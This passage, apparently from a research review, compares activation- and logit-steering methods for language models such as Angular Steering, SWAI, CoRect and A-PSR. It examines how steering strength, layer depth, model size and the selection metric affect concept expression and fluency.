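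Vu and Nguyen steered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to every tenth degree of the circle, using a variant that rotates a hidden state only if it already points toward the chosen behaviour. They tested the steered models on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Scores mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered models, and some were higher, but Qwen2.5-3B's scores dropped between 160° and 280°.

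When Vu and Nguyen rotated every hidden state instead, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters still wrote coherent text at every angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were often incoherent over a wide range of angles. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models pack several features into the same plane, so a rotation meant for one feature disturbs the others. A model may therefore be unable to use a hidden state even when its length is normal.

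Yang and colleagues got less favourable results for rotation when they tested Spherical Steering, which turns the whole hidden state toward a target direction while preserving its length. In the smaller model, it reduced relevance and fluency more than it improved expression of the concept. In the larger model, it gained no more than the random control. These results show that preserving length isn't enough, though they aren't direct evidence against Angular Steering, which rotates only within one plane. Neither group tested whether rotation helps a model follow a passage.

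### Output methods have a best strength too

The same rise and fall appears when a method doesn't edit the hidden states. In a method called SWAI, An and colleagues used a fixed logit bias to control reading level. Accuracy and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, both peaked at a bias of 1.5.

SWAI scores every token by how much more common it is in texts of the wanted reading level than in other texts. At each step, it adds the same δ to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among the model's most likely ones. Ignoring sampling temperature, this multiplies the odds of a favoured token against one that isn't favoured by about 4.5 at δ = 1.5 and about 12 at δ = 2.5. For a given text so far, raising δ can only increase the total probability of the favoured tokens. The fall in accuracy must therefore come from the text that builds up over many steps, as each badly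 fitting word that gets chosen becomes part of the context for the next.

Ma and colleagues attribute the decline in CoRect's curve at α = 2 to distorted hidden states. The decline alone doesn't prove this, because a simple logit bias also produces one. Running the equivalent logit bias described earlier at the same strengths would help show whether distortion is needed to explain the decline.

Whether SWAI degraded the text at its working strength also depended on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, its rewrites for reading level were more predictable than those from prompting alone (perplexity of 8.9 against 12.0), but its rewrites for politeness were less predictable (25.9 against 18.6).

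### Choosing a strength

Researchers usually try several strengths on a validation set. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength that doesn't make the output clearly degenerate, for example by collapsing onto a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. They then recommend choosing the strength within that range that has the greatest effect while keeping the loss of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a set limit.

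The measure used for picking matters as much as the search. Yang and colleagues choose strengths by the harmonic mean of the scores for concept C, relevance I and fluency F:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0, and a zero on any of the three makes the harmonic mean zero. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. For context-following, the validation questions should include some where memory and passage agree, because choosing α on NQ-Swap alone rewards any strength that makes the model copy the passage.

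A strength chosen on one kind of input may also be wrong for another. Yang and colleagues picked each method's strength on English instructions, then used the same strength on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. For DiffMean in the smaller model, measuring only the concept gain would have missed the problem, because the gain stayed at 0.31 while the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

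Exact neutralising avoids the search, because CoRect's correction at α = 1 adjusts itself to the prompt and the layer. *Directional ablation*, an older technique that Vu and Nguyen discuss, does something similar to a whole hidden state by removing the part that lies along an unwanted direction d of unit length:

h′ = h − (h·d) · d.

CoRect at α = 1 is in effect a one-sided version of this, since it removes the component along w from a feed-forward output only when that component is negative. The drawback is that the strength can't vary, while some prompts will need more than neutralising to bring out the passage's answer and others will need no correction at all.

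Another option is to set the strength separately for each input. The theory supports this, because the α at which a token's probability peaks depends on the text before it. A-PSR uses a trained gate to set the strength at each token based on the current hidden state. It achieved the largest concept gains in the table above. AUSteer also adapts its strength but did no better than the random control, so A-PSR's success may be due as much to training as to adaptation.

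An edit that aims at one token can adapt its strength only so far before it becomes little different from forcing. CoRect could in principle calculate g/S at each step and use a strength just above it, the smallest that puts the target first. If it always did this, it would print the target whenever some layer opposed it. CoRect can avoid printing a bad target only because its strength does not always increase enough to close the gap. An adaptive rule would need some evidence about whether the target is right, as well as the strength needed to put it first.

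The strength needed also depends on the layer. Vu and Nguyen confirmed by measurement that hidden states grow much longer with depth, so adding the same vector turns them less. If a vector of length 5 is perpendicular to a hidden state of length 10, adding it turns the state by about 27°. If the state has a length of 100, it turns by only about 3°. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models to answer in a different language and found that low strengths worked in the earlier layers, while later layers needed higher ones. Edits to later layers also have fewer layers left to act through, which may be part of the reason.

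Strengths would be easier to compare across layers if they were expressed as a fraction of the hidden state's typical length, though the layers would still respond differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering in the middle and late layers brought up words more closely related to the concept than steering in the early layers did. Spreading an edit over many layers may help. A-PSR increased the concept's presence more than its single-layer version did in both models Yang and colleagues tested, and it reduced relevance and fluency less. CoRect's α is harder to compare because S adds up the suppression from every edited layer, so including more layers can make the total correction larger even when α is fixed at 1.
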